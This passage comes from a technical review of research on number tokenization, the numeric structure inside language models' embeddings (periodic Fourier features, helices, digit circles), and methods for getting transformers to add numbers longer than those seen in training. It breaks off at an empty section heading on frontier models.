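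Yang and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test. They trained transformers from scratch with tokens of one, two or three digits, each model on a single task: adding whole numbers, adding decimals or multiplying whole numbers. The training numbers had up to eight digits. They aligned the tokens by place value to avoid the problem with grouping from the left. On new problems of the same lengths, models with 900 million parameters did best with one-digit tokens on all three tasks and poorly with three-digit tokens. Results were similar for models with 100 million and 3 billion parameters. Larger models made better use of two-digit and three-digit tokens, but these never clearly outperformed one-digit tokens.

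Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, measured how much data each scheme needs. They trained open Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on 8,192 to 524,288 problems with numbers of up to ten digits. When trained from random weights, models of every size needed fewer examples to reach the same performance with single-digit tokens. On addition problems, more data narrowed the gap because accuracy approached 100%. On multiplication problems, where hardly any answers were completely right, more data widened the gap in how closely the answers resembled the correct ones.

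When Zhou and colleagues started from the pretrained Pythia models instead, digits and chunks did about equally well at addition, though digits kept an advantage in multiplication. Pythia's tokenizer uses multi-digit tokens, so these models already had experience with chunks. The digit models still caught up at addition, which is a point in favour of digits, but the result also shows that enough earlier training can make up for much of the disadvantage of chunks.

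Zhou and colleagues think that digit tokens need less data because each one occurs more often. A nine-digit number contains nine tokens drawn from ten possible digits, or three tokens drawn from a thousand possible chunks. If all digits are equally likely, a given digit token occurs 300 times as often as a given chunk. This probably explains part of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it. In Baeumel and colleagues' experiment, even the earliest of the five selected all-chunk checkpoints had trained on each answer token about 15,000 times, and it still got more than a tenth of the test sums wrong.

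*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) trained small language models on several numerical tasks together with ordinary text. Here too, single-digit tokens consistently did better than tokens of up to three digits, but they produced the longest sequences.

Three-digit tokens still have an advantage because they make numbers shorter. A nine-digit number takes three steps to write with them and nine with single-digit tokens, which also require the model to keep more tokens in memory. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers accept slower learning during training in return for a model that is faster and cheaper to run. Changing the scheme later is difficult. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further on their tasks) with new ways of splitting numbers, every version did worse than the same model fine-tuned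 with its original tokens.

### Comparing released models

The advantage of digit tokens is hard to find in released models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier paper by Baeumel and others, tested four of them on simple addition. Of the three that use chunk tokens, two versions of Llama 3 scored 100% and OLMo 2 7B scored 99%. Gemma 2 9B, which uses digit tokens, scored 98.5%. The chunk models also processed the digits of a number along separate internal paths, even though chunk tokens do not separate the digits. With enough training, then, a model can learn from chunks what the small all-chunk model failed to learn reliably.

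Sums this easy leave little room for scores to differ. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a chunk-token model from 2024, to add whole numbers without writing out any steps, it was almost always right with up to four digits, about 80% right with five to eight, and only 15% right with 15 to 20. But Gemma and Llama also differ in size, training data and much else, so even on harder problems, neither a gap nor a tie between their scores would show whether tokenization makes a difference.

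Many researchers compare such models without mentioning that they split numbers differently. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from four major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, which they found by searching titles for words such as "math" and "number" and then checked by hand. Only 11 stated how the models they tested split numbers. Another 83 (69%) compared digit-token models with chunk-token models without saying so. Of the rest, 20 tested only one kind of model, and 6 included models whose tokenizers are not public. The effect of tokenization on the results could be negligible in some of the 83 papers and decisive in others, but the papers don't report enough for readers to tell which.

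## The number structure that pretrained models learn from text

Llama 3 adds numbers like 347 and 348 almost perfectly, although the lookup that turns chunk tokens into vectors does not itself place them near each other. The model must therefore learn how numbers are related during training. Inside pretrained models, researchers have found repeating patterns that determine a number's last digit and a less exact record of its size.

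### Patterns that repeat every two, five or ten numbers

Imagine winding the whole numbers around a clock face with ten marks, so that each number n sits at the point

(cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

Counting up by one moves the point one mark along, and after ten steps it returns to where it started. Coordinates like these, which repeat with a fixed period, are called Fourier features. A circle with period 2 has one mark for even numbers and one for odd, and a circle with period 5 has a mark for each remainder after division by 5. The table gives the marks for four numbers.

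| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 347 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 348 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 90,008 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Periods 2 and 5 are enough to determine the last digit, because 8 is the only even digit that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. But the rows for 8, 348 and 90,008 are identical, so these coordinates contain no information about size. To represent size, a model needs a much longer period or a coordinate that grows with the number. Longer periods are less exact, because neighboring numbers are closer together on the circle. The points for 347 and 348 are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, but only 0.36 degrees apart on a circle with period 1,000.

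On a circle, addition also becomes rotation. Moving five marks forward from 7 ends at 2, the last digit of 47 + 35. The same movement gives the last digit of 90,047 + 35.

To look for repeating patterns in number embeddings, researchers list one coordinate's values for 0, 1, 2 and so on, then apply a Fourier transform. The transform breaks the list into waves and measures the strength of each, so a coordinate that repeats every ten numbers produces a spike at period 10.

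### Adding with circles

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the Fourier spectrum of the number embeddings of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the model further on sums of two numbers up to 260, where every number and every answer is one token, and it solved 99.7% of new sums. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of even numbers or of numbers ending in 8, so 108 scored highest because it was the only number in all three groups.

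The researchers then removed either the slow waves (periods longer than about ten) or the fast ones from the outputs of the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, the latter of which process each position separately. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Layers affected | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
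| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |

Removing the slow waves from the feed-forward layers made the model's answers off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers made the answers off by less than 6. The model therefore computes the approximate size and the last digit largely in different types of layer.

The embeddings owe this structure to pretraining. When Zhou, Fu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the sums alone, starting from random weights, it developed no such spikes, reached 94.4% and often missed by one. The much smaller GPT-2 Small reached only 54% from random weights. With pretrained embeddings, frozen during training, it reached 100% from each of five random starting points. (Other researchers build the waves into the embeddings by hand.)

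Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a shape for the whole vector. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three open models: GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Early in each model, the vector for a number a is roughly

vector(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted matrix. The first term is a straight line, and the other eight form four circles, one for each value of T. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so the researchers call the full version a generalised helix.

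To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real vector and 3.1 for a polynomial with as many terms. The helix's circles without its straight line raised the score by 6.8, so the line contributes little to addition. In some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than an approximation that assumed no particular shape, which suggests that the vectors contain further structure.

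Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for the answer, and later layers turn that helix into token scores. How the middle layers carry out the rotation remains unknown. The answer helix explained less of Llama's behaviour than of GPT-J's, so Llama may use other methods as well.

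Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the structure as a separate circle for each digit, with ten positions marked on it. They looked for these circles with probes in Llama 3 8B, which uses chunk tokens, and Mistral 7B, which uses digit tokens. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes read every digit of a test number correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. When the numbers were expressed in base 5, accuracy was 67% and 72%, and in the other bases from 2 to 14 it never exceeded 16%. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number were correct less than 1% of the time. The digit circles partly carried over to number words, as probes trained only on digits read "zero" to "fifty" with up to 69% accuracy.

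A circle with period 100 is similar to a circle for the tens digit, but the two place numbers differently. On the period-100 circle, 39 is next to 40, and 30 is a tenth of a turn from 40. The tens-digit circle puts 30 and 39 at the same point and 40 at the next point.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the digit circles. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, though about half the answers were close to it. A similar change along a straight line worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the model probably also represents the number in other ways.

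### Mistakes in steps of ten

When a language model gets a sum wrong, it often gets just one digit wrong. If the right answer is 833, it is more likely to write 823 or 633 than 831. A model that added plain quantities with some noise would mostly be off by one or two. Zhou, Fu and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers, 73% of Phi-2's, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's were off by a multiple of ten. Levy and Geva saw the same pattern when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last.

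Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong answer, it was ten too low in 46% of cases and ten too high in 28%. GPT-J and Llama wrote each answer as a single token, so the pattern can't come from writing one digit at a time. There was also no sign of missed carries, since answers that were ten too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry. The more likely cause is the final step, where the scores of possible answers rise and fall every ten numbers, so the answers ten above and ten below the right one also score highly.

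Accuracy in comparing numbers also depends little on how far apart they are. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed, even though numbers with different hundreds are at least 100 apart.

### Spikes without a readable last digit

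*Convergent Evolution*, by an overlapping team (Fu and colleagues), shows that a spike at period 10 doesn't establish that a model's embeddings contain the last digit in usable form. The spikes appeared in every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models, and older word vectors such as GloVe. They also appeared without any model, in counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large body of web text, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 much more often than 53 or 207.

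Fu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test: whether a linear probe can read the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from a number's embedding. They report Cohen's κ, which sets guessing at 0 and perfect accuracy at 100:

κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

where T is the number of possible remainders. For the last digit, T is 10, so a κ of 85 means an accuracy of about 87%.

Among several models of up to about 300 million parameters trained on the same text, a transformer scored 85 for the last digit, and two recent recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored 78 and 77. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored about 0, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Adding shortcuts around the LSTM's layers raised its score to 39. Training the transformer with a different algorithm lowered its score to 72.

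Changing the text had as large an effect. Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of its data, all of which left the spikes almost unchanged:

| What the model trained on | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| One number visible at a time | 45 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41 |
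| Runs of numbers from other documents in place of the original ones | 29 |
| Random numbers with the original overall frequencies | about 0 |

A readable last digit therefore comes partly from the words around a number and partly from the other numbers nearby, while frequencies alone produce only the spikes.

The team also proved that a spike at period T is necessary, but not sufficient, for the probe to read a number's remainder after division by T. Let Φ be the total strength of all waves that repeat every T numbers, and group the N numbers by their remainder. The average squared distance between the centres of these groups and the overall centre is exactly Φ/N. If Φ is zero, all the groups have the same centre, and logistic regression, the probe in these experiments, can do no better than guessing, although some other linear rules could. However large Φ is, there are embeddings from which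 no linear classifier can read the remainder noticeably better than chance.

The proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate. For T = 10, a simple version is

e(n) = last digit + B × (the number formed by the other digits)

With B = 0.001, 347 becomes 7.034. All numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, so a classifier can separate the ten groups perfectly. With B = 20, 347 becomes 687, 348 becomes 688 and 357 becomes 707, so the numbers form a line with a gap after every ten. A linear classifier can only cut this line into ten stretches, and any long stretch contains all the last digits in nearly equal numbers, so the classifier's accuracy can't exceed 10.9%. Yet Φ is the same for both values of B, because B moves all ten group centres by the same amount.

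The probe's success depends on how far apart the groups are compared with the spread inside each group. By this measure, the LSTM's embeddings were about a hundred times worse than the transformer's. The result weakens any argument based on spikes alone, but it doesn't undermine the experiments in which Zhou, Fu and colleagues removed waves and Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced vectors, because those changed the models' answers.

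Large pretrained models pass the stricter test. In eight of them, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, κ was at least 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For remainders after division by 7, which the decimal digits don't show directly, κ was at or near chance in seven of the models but 84 in DeepSeek-V3.

Fu and colleagues also report that their transformer learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster after training on the original text than after training on random numbers. The readable remainders may explain this, but using random numbers also removed everything else the model could learn about numbers from text, including their size.

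### Remainders from addition

Models can also acquire this structure without any text, by training on sums alone. Whether they do depends on how many tokens each number has. With chunks of three digits that line up by place value, each chunk of the answer follows the equation

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the matching chunks of the two numbers, γᵢ is the carry from the chunk to the right (0 or 1), and "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. In 12,650 + 7,480, the right-hand chunks add up to 1,130. The answer keeps 130 and carries 1, and the left-hand chunks give 12 + 7 + 1 = 20, for a total of 20,130.

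The model therefore has to learn that 650 + 480 and 50 + 80 both leave a remainder of 130 when divided by 1,000. This remainder also determines the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, because 1,000 is divisible by all three. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on numbers of up to nine digits, every run developed spikes at these periods, and probes could recover the remainders almost perfectly.

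They then trained the same transformer on sums with answers no larger than 999, where every number is one token and no sum wraps around. The researchers point out that the training examples would be identical if addition wrapped around at 1,111 instead of 1,000, so nothing in them favors learning remainders. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance. With one training algorithm, the model eventually learned to solve new sums when training began from one random starting point but not from another.

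Memorisation may confound this contrast. There are only about 500,000 of the shorter sums, so the model saw each one roughly a thousand times and could memorise them, while the longer sums were far more varied. The team also compared two tokenizers on the same six-digit sums, which avoids this problem, and got the same result. But a vocabulary with a token for most six-digit numbers also gives each token much less training, which could itself prevent the structure from forming.

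The result may help explain why the small all-chunk model in Baeumel and colleagues' experiments had the most trouble with the units digit, since its sums never wrapped around either.

### Reading size from the vectors

To find out whether models also record a number's size, most researchers train a linear probe to predict its value. They report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained such probes on the internal vectors of language models to predict the logarithm of each number. "Linearly" in the title therefore describes the probe, not the spacing of the numbers. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000, while 500 and 501 nearly coincide.

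*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) also reports compressed spacing, which it compares to the way people judge quantities. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) notes that a short piece of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight, so a linear readout can work well over a limited range even if the overall spacing is logarithmic. The paper planned to test for repeating patterns only if smooth curves fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20. Every fit had an R² above 0.68, so it did not run that test, and its result is not evidence against Fourier features.

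The scores depend heavily on the test. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports an R² above 0.998 for the logarithms of numbers in Mistral 7B on one dataset and 0.51 on another.

Even a high R² can be too low for arithmetic. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line with this R² to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers by adding their positions on the line. This gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Circles with short periods can correct such errors because they keep neighbouring numbers far apart.

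Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue that earlier probes did poorly because they assumed the wrong shape for the embeddings. Their probe, with built-in sine waves, recovered exact values from the embeddings of a range of open models almost perfectly. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the finding to numbers in ordinary sentences, using six models from three families. Their wave-based probe was sometimes slightly less accurate than other probes in particular layers, but it wasn't consistently worse in any of the models.

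Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, measured how much of the variation between vectors is related to the size of the number. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. Each text was a single number. Besides the linear readout, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If the vectors lay on a straight line, this direction would account for all the variation.

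| Numbers | R² of the linear readout | Variation along the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals from 0 to 1 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 3% to 36% |
| Decimals from −1 to 1 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 3% to 55% |
| Positive and negative integers of up to 20 digits | 0.48 to 1.00 | 2% to 44% |

The widely quoted summary of this work, an R² of at least 0.95 and under 40% of the variation, fits only the first row. On decimals from 0 to 1, an R² of 0.95 allows a typical error of about 0.06. The readout got worse as the researchers added decimal places, although the later places barely change a number's size. A model that responds to the digits as a string would behave this way. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* similarly finds that language models' similarity judgements mix numerical closeness with similarity of spelling.

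These figures show that the vectors don't lie on a straight line, but not that they are discontinuous, as the title claims. If numbers were evenly spaced around one large circle, neighbours would always be close together, yet the main direction would account for only half the variation. For a helix with several circles, that share would be even lower. Some of the remaining variation, which Davies and colleagues call noise, may be the Fourier features that models use for exact arithmetic.

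The evidence is better for breaks at particular points. In three of Davies and colleagues' models, the main direction for integers from −1,000 to 1,000 separated negative from positive numbers and contained almost no other information about size. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp jump between 99 and 100, where numbers gain a third digit but still fit into one token.

### What this means for new numbers

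The studies of pretrained models kept some numbers out of the probes and fitted curves, but those numbers were still in the models' training text. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with period 100 to the numbers below 100 that don't end in 3, and 93 then landed between 89 and 95. The vectors are therefore regular enough for a researcher to interpolate between them, but this doesn't show where training would have put 93 if it had never appeared in the text. Training probably wouldn't have put it anywhere useful, since the transformer trained on random numbers had encountered every number token many times and its embeddings still had no readable last digit. The pretrained structure therefore probably helps with interpolation only on new problems with familiar numbers, such as the sums that GPT-2 Small solved with pretrained embeddings.

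The two kinds of structure should behave differently in value extrapolation, although none of these experiments tested this directly. A rotation by five marks gives the right last digit for numbers of any size, so a model that can place a larger number on its circles could keep getting last digits right. But a readout of size fitted to one range may fail in the next, as Wallace and colleagues found just above 150, and the jump at 100 in GPT-J suggests that patterns among two-digit numbers need not continue among three-digit ones. Wrong answers are therefore likely to have the right last digit but the wrong size.

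Llama 3 has single tokens only for numbers up to 999, so it has to combine several vectors to represent longer numbers. Fu and colleagues found that it does so for numbers of up to six digits. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token could read the remainder after division by 1,000 with a κ of 92. This is promising for length extrapolation because the carry equation is the same for every chunk, so a model that has learned it for two chunks could in principle apply it to ten. But to use the equation, the model must first find the matching chunks and the carry, and a readable remainder doesn't help with either.

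## Adding numbers longer than any seen in training

Digit tokens look well suited to length extrapolation. There are only ten of them, and long addition applies the same rule in every column, which is the carry equation for chunks with 10 in place of 1,000. Each column combines one of ten digits from each number with a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 cases. A few thousand random five-digit sums contain every case many times, so a fifty-digit sum involves no new ones.

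Most transformers trained on short sums still fail when the numbers are slightly longer than those in training. The main difficulty is finding which two digits to add. With one token per digit, the units digits in 347 + 231 are four tokens apart. They are 21 tokens apart in a sum of two 20-digit numbers, and 31 apart with 30-digit numbers. A model trained on up to 20 digits has never had to match digits 31 tokens apart, so its training never penalised a matching method that fails at that distance.

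In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare this to a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke defined an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. Similarly, a training set of sums with up to 20 digits fits infinitely many rules that differ from addition only at 21 digits and beyond. Which rule a model learns depends on things other than the examples, such as how it encodes positions and the order in which it writes the digits, both of which researchers have tried changing.

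### Writing the place value into the text

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, varied how numbers were written. They first tested T5, a pretrained Google model that generates text answers to text questions, on numbers no longer than those in training. The table shows the results for a 220-million-parameter T5 with only 1,000 training sums.

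| How the text presents 832 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| 832, split irregularly by the tokenizer | zero from 5 digits |
| 8 3 2 | falls to zero at 15 digits |
| 8_3_2 | falls to zero at 15 digits |
| 0 8 3 2, padded to a fixed length | about 20% at 15 digits |
| eight hundred thirty-two | 40% to 60% from 5 to 15 digits, fails at 20 |
| 8 100 3 10 2 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |
| 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |

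In the last two formats, a marker after a digit gives its place value, so the model can match digits by their markers instead of counting positions. After training on ten million sums, models using any format except the first were more than 99.9% accurate on numbers of up to 30 digits. Within the training range, therefore, the format mainly affects how much data the model needs.

Longer numbers were another matter, even with the markers. Nogueira and colleagues trained four sizes of T5 on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested them at 60:

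| Parameters | Answer in normal order | Answer with units first |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 220 million | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| 770 million | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 98.8% | 97.4% |

The largest model nearly solved the task at 60 digits, but those numbers were only a fifth longer than the 50-digit numbers in training. When the training numbers stopped at 15 digits, the three larger models all scored zero on 20-digit numbers. The normal digit order worked better than the reverse, which is surprising because writing the units first lets a model handle each carry as it arises. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the normal order helps because the first marker sets the answer's length before the model writes the rest.

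They also trained the 770-million-parameter model on numbers of up to 30 digits and tested it on 60-digit numbers. Its accuracy was between 20% and 50%, whether it had 100,000, one million or ten million training sums. As training went on, accuracy within the training range always reached 100%, while accuracy on longer numbers eventually began to fall. When this decline began varied greatly between runs that differed only in the random seed for the training data.

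One wrong answer had 61 digits, so its markers should have counted down from 10e60 to 10e0. The model wrote the first 23 correctly, down to 10e38, then jumped to 10e27 and counted correctly from there to the end, leaving out ten digits. Training answers had at most 31 digits, so the model had trained on 10e27 but never on 10e38. The markers show which digits belong together, but longer numbers need new markers. Models of other sizes, trained on other amounts of data, also skipped markers.

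### Giving matching digits the same position vector

Later methods avoid new labels by starting the count at a random point during training. One early version, index hints, puts a letter in front of each digit. With the units first, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes a3b5c6 + a9b4 = a2b0c7, and another training example might start at k instead of a. The letters double the length of the answer, and the results were unreliable. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that models with index hints that differed only in their random seeds ranged from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90.

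McLeish and colleagues moved the labels from the text into the position encoding, in a scheme called Abacus Embeddings. It writes every number with its units first and labels each digit by its place in the number, so all units digits share one label, all tens digits share the next, and so on. The model adds a learned vector for each label to the digit's embedding. The labels start at 1 during testing, but during training they start at a random number from 1 to 100, the same for every number in a sum.

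| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Abacus label, starting at 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Abacus label, starting at 41 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 0 | 41 | 42 | 0 | 41 | 42 | 43 |

To write the digit labelled 42, the model needs the two input digits labelled 42 and the carry, however long the numbers are. Because the count can start as high as 100, the model learns vectors for labels up to about 120, although no training number has more than 20 digits. So at test time, both the symbol and the label of a long number's 80th digit have appeared in training. Only the length of the run of digits is new, which makes the task much closer to interpolation. The method can't go past the highest label in training, but a wider range of starting points raises that limit.

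The researchers trained 16-layer transformers from scratch on 20 million sums, using one graphics card for a day. On sums with numbers longer than any in training, up to 100 digits, the models got every digit right in 92.9% of cases. This rose to 99.1% in a version that runs a block of eight layers twice and feeds the original input back in. Both figures are averages over three runs. The models could also solve problems with 120 digits.

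McLeish and colleagues tested Abacus Embeddings on sorting, training models on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. On numbers of up to 30 digits, Abacus Embeddings scored 69%, compared with 55% for FIRE, a general-purpose position encoding. On lists of up to 30 numbers, they scored 10%, compared with 21% for FIRE. The labels help a model line up digits within numbers but don't help it keep track of more numbers.

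Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, independently developed nearly the same scheme. They reversed only the answer and padded the shorter number with zeros to match the longer one. Their models had a single layer, and they counted a length as solved if the median accuracy over eight runs was above 95%. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, 20 digits for 135, and 30 digits for 200, the longest those models could take. In a separate experiment, training on up to 160 digits extended the range to 500. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose each run's checkpoint by its loss on 200-digit sums.

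A comparison with ordinary positions helps explain why giving matching digits the same position label works. One set of models numbered the tokens consecutively from a random starting point, so training covered every position vector, but matching digits had different vectors. Those models did not extrapolate well, which suggests that the shared labels matter as well as the training of every vector.

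Cho and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer with shared labels can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its vectors. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In their experiments, six-layer models did slightly worse than shallower ones on the longest sums, although they could represent the same solution. The researchers suspect that deeper models learn shortcuts that work only in the training range.

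### Reaching thousands of digits

Some recent methods work on longer numbers or don't need special labels. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) keeps the ordinary transformer and its position encoding. The model first trains on sums of 1 to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. It then answers 50,000 sums that are one digit longer, trains on its own answers, and repeats. After more than 80 rounds, it was nearly perfect at 100 digits. This differs from going straight from 20 digits to 100, because each round requires length extrapolation by only one digit and the final model has trained on numbers almost as long as those in the test.

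Other researchers change the network itself. The model in *Rational Transductors* (2026) has a component suited to learning finite-state machines, which are procedures that move between a fixed set of states. Addition needs only two states, "carry" and "no carry". After training on numbers of 10 to 40 digits, the model had perfect accuracy on numbers of up to 1,000 digits. An ordinary transformer scored 0% at 100 digits, but it used a separate learned vector for each position, and the vectors for positions beyond the training lengths would have been untrained.

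The longest extrapolation comes from *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), which doesn't use a transformer. Several of its models trained on numbers of at most three digits and could add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. In multiplication, they went from five digits in training to 1,000 in testing. Success varied with the training schedule, and longer training didn't always help.

| Method | Digits in training | Longest numbers solved | What it relies on |
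|---|---|---|---|
| McLeish and colleagues | up to 20 | 100 to 120 | units first, shared labels |
| Cho and colleagues | up to 30 | 200 | reversed answer, zero-padding, shared labels |
| *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* | up to 16, then one more each round | 100 | units first, repeated training on its own answers |
| *Rational Transductors* | 10 to 40 | 1,000 | a component suited to tracking the carry |
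| *Differentiable Exact Learning* | up to 3 | 5,000 | a specialised design that learns short procedures |

The two designs with the longest ranges are those that most resemble the pencil-and-paper method. They show that a network can learn exact addition from short examples if its structure favours a step-by-step rule. The structure of an ordinary transformer does not, and *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still describes ordinary transformers as struggling with longer binary sums unless they have index hints.

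### Adding place-value labels to a pretrained model

All these models learned nothing but arithmetic or similar exercises. McLeish and colleagues did not test whether Abacus Embeddings would work in a model that also handles ordinary text. Barman and colleagues came closer by adding similar labels to Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, and fine-tuning it on sums of up to 20 digits:

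| Version | Up to 20 digits | 21 or 22 digits | 23 or 24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With place-value labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The labels helped a lot, but accuracy fell by more than half within four extra digits, while McLeish and colleagues' models still worked with 80 or more. The amount of training may explain part of the difference, since Barman and colleagues typically used 50,000 sums per model and McLeish and colleagues used 20 million. The new labels also have to work alongside a pretrained model's existing position encoding and ways of handling digits. Size alone did not solve the problem. After ordinary fine-tuning on numbers of up to 30 digits, the 7-billion-parameter Lucie scored 98.6% in that range, 13.6% at 31 or 32 digits and 2.3% at 33 or 34.

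Barman and colleagues also tested whether clearer internal information about the answer would help. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, a linear probe could read the last digits of both numbers, but it could read the last digit of their sum only 13% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then added a vector computed from each number's value, along with training objectives about digits and carries, and the probe's accuracy on the sum's last digit rose to 85%. The model still could not reliably add longer numbers. After training on up to 15 digits, it solved only 27% of sums with 16 or 17 digits and 0.1% with 18 or 19.

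### When a longer number needs another chunk

With chunk tokens, an extra digit doesn't always add a token. Numbers of 20 and 21 digits both take seven chunks of up to three digits, and an eighth is needed only at 22 digits. If the chunks start from the right, the 21st digit only lengthens the first chunk from two digits to three. If they start from the left, as in most released models, it lengthens the last chunk and changes the place value of the first six. *IGC* (2025), which attaches a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B, notes that this makes it harder for the model to find which token holds the units, tens or hundreds, because the answer depends on the length of the whole number.

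Splitting numbers into three-digit chunks also gives the addition rule far more cases. Two single digits and a carry have 200 possible combinations, while two chunks and a carry have two million. A small training set could include every digit combination, but a model that uses chunks has to generalise from a fraction of the combinations even before the numbers get longer.

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers that split numbers into two-digit chunks from the right. The training numbers mostly had one to five digits, which need at most three chunks. A six-digit number also fits into three, but numbers of seven to ten digits need four or five. On these longer numbers, every model scored zero in addition, subtraction and multiplication, and even in adding 1, where most of the digits usually stay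 the same.

The extra chunks may not be the only cause. Meng and colleagues began each problem with a field giving the number of digits, so the longer problems also started with an unfamiliar value. Some models also hadn't mastered addition within the training range, where accuracy was 86% for transformers trained on eight tasks and 35% for those trained on sixteen.

### Long sums in frontier models

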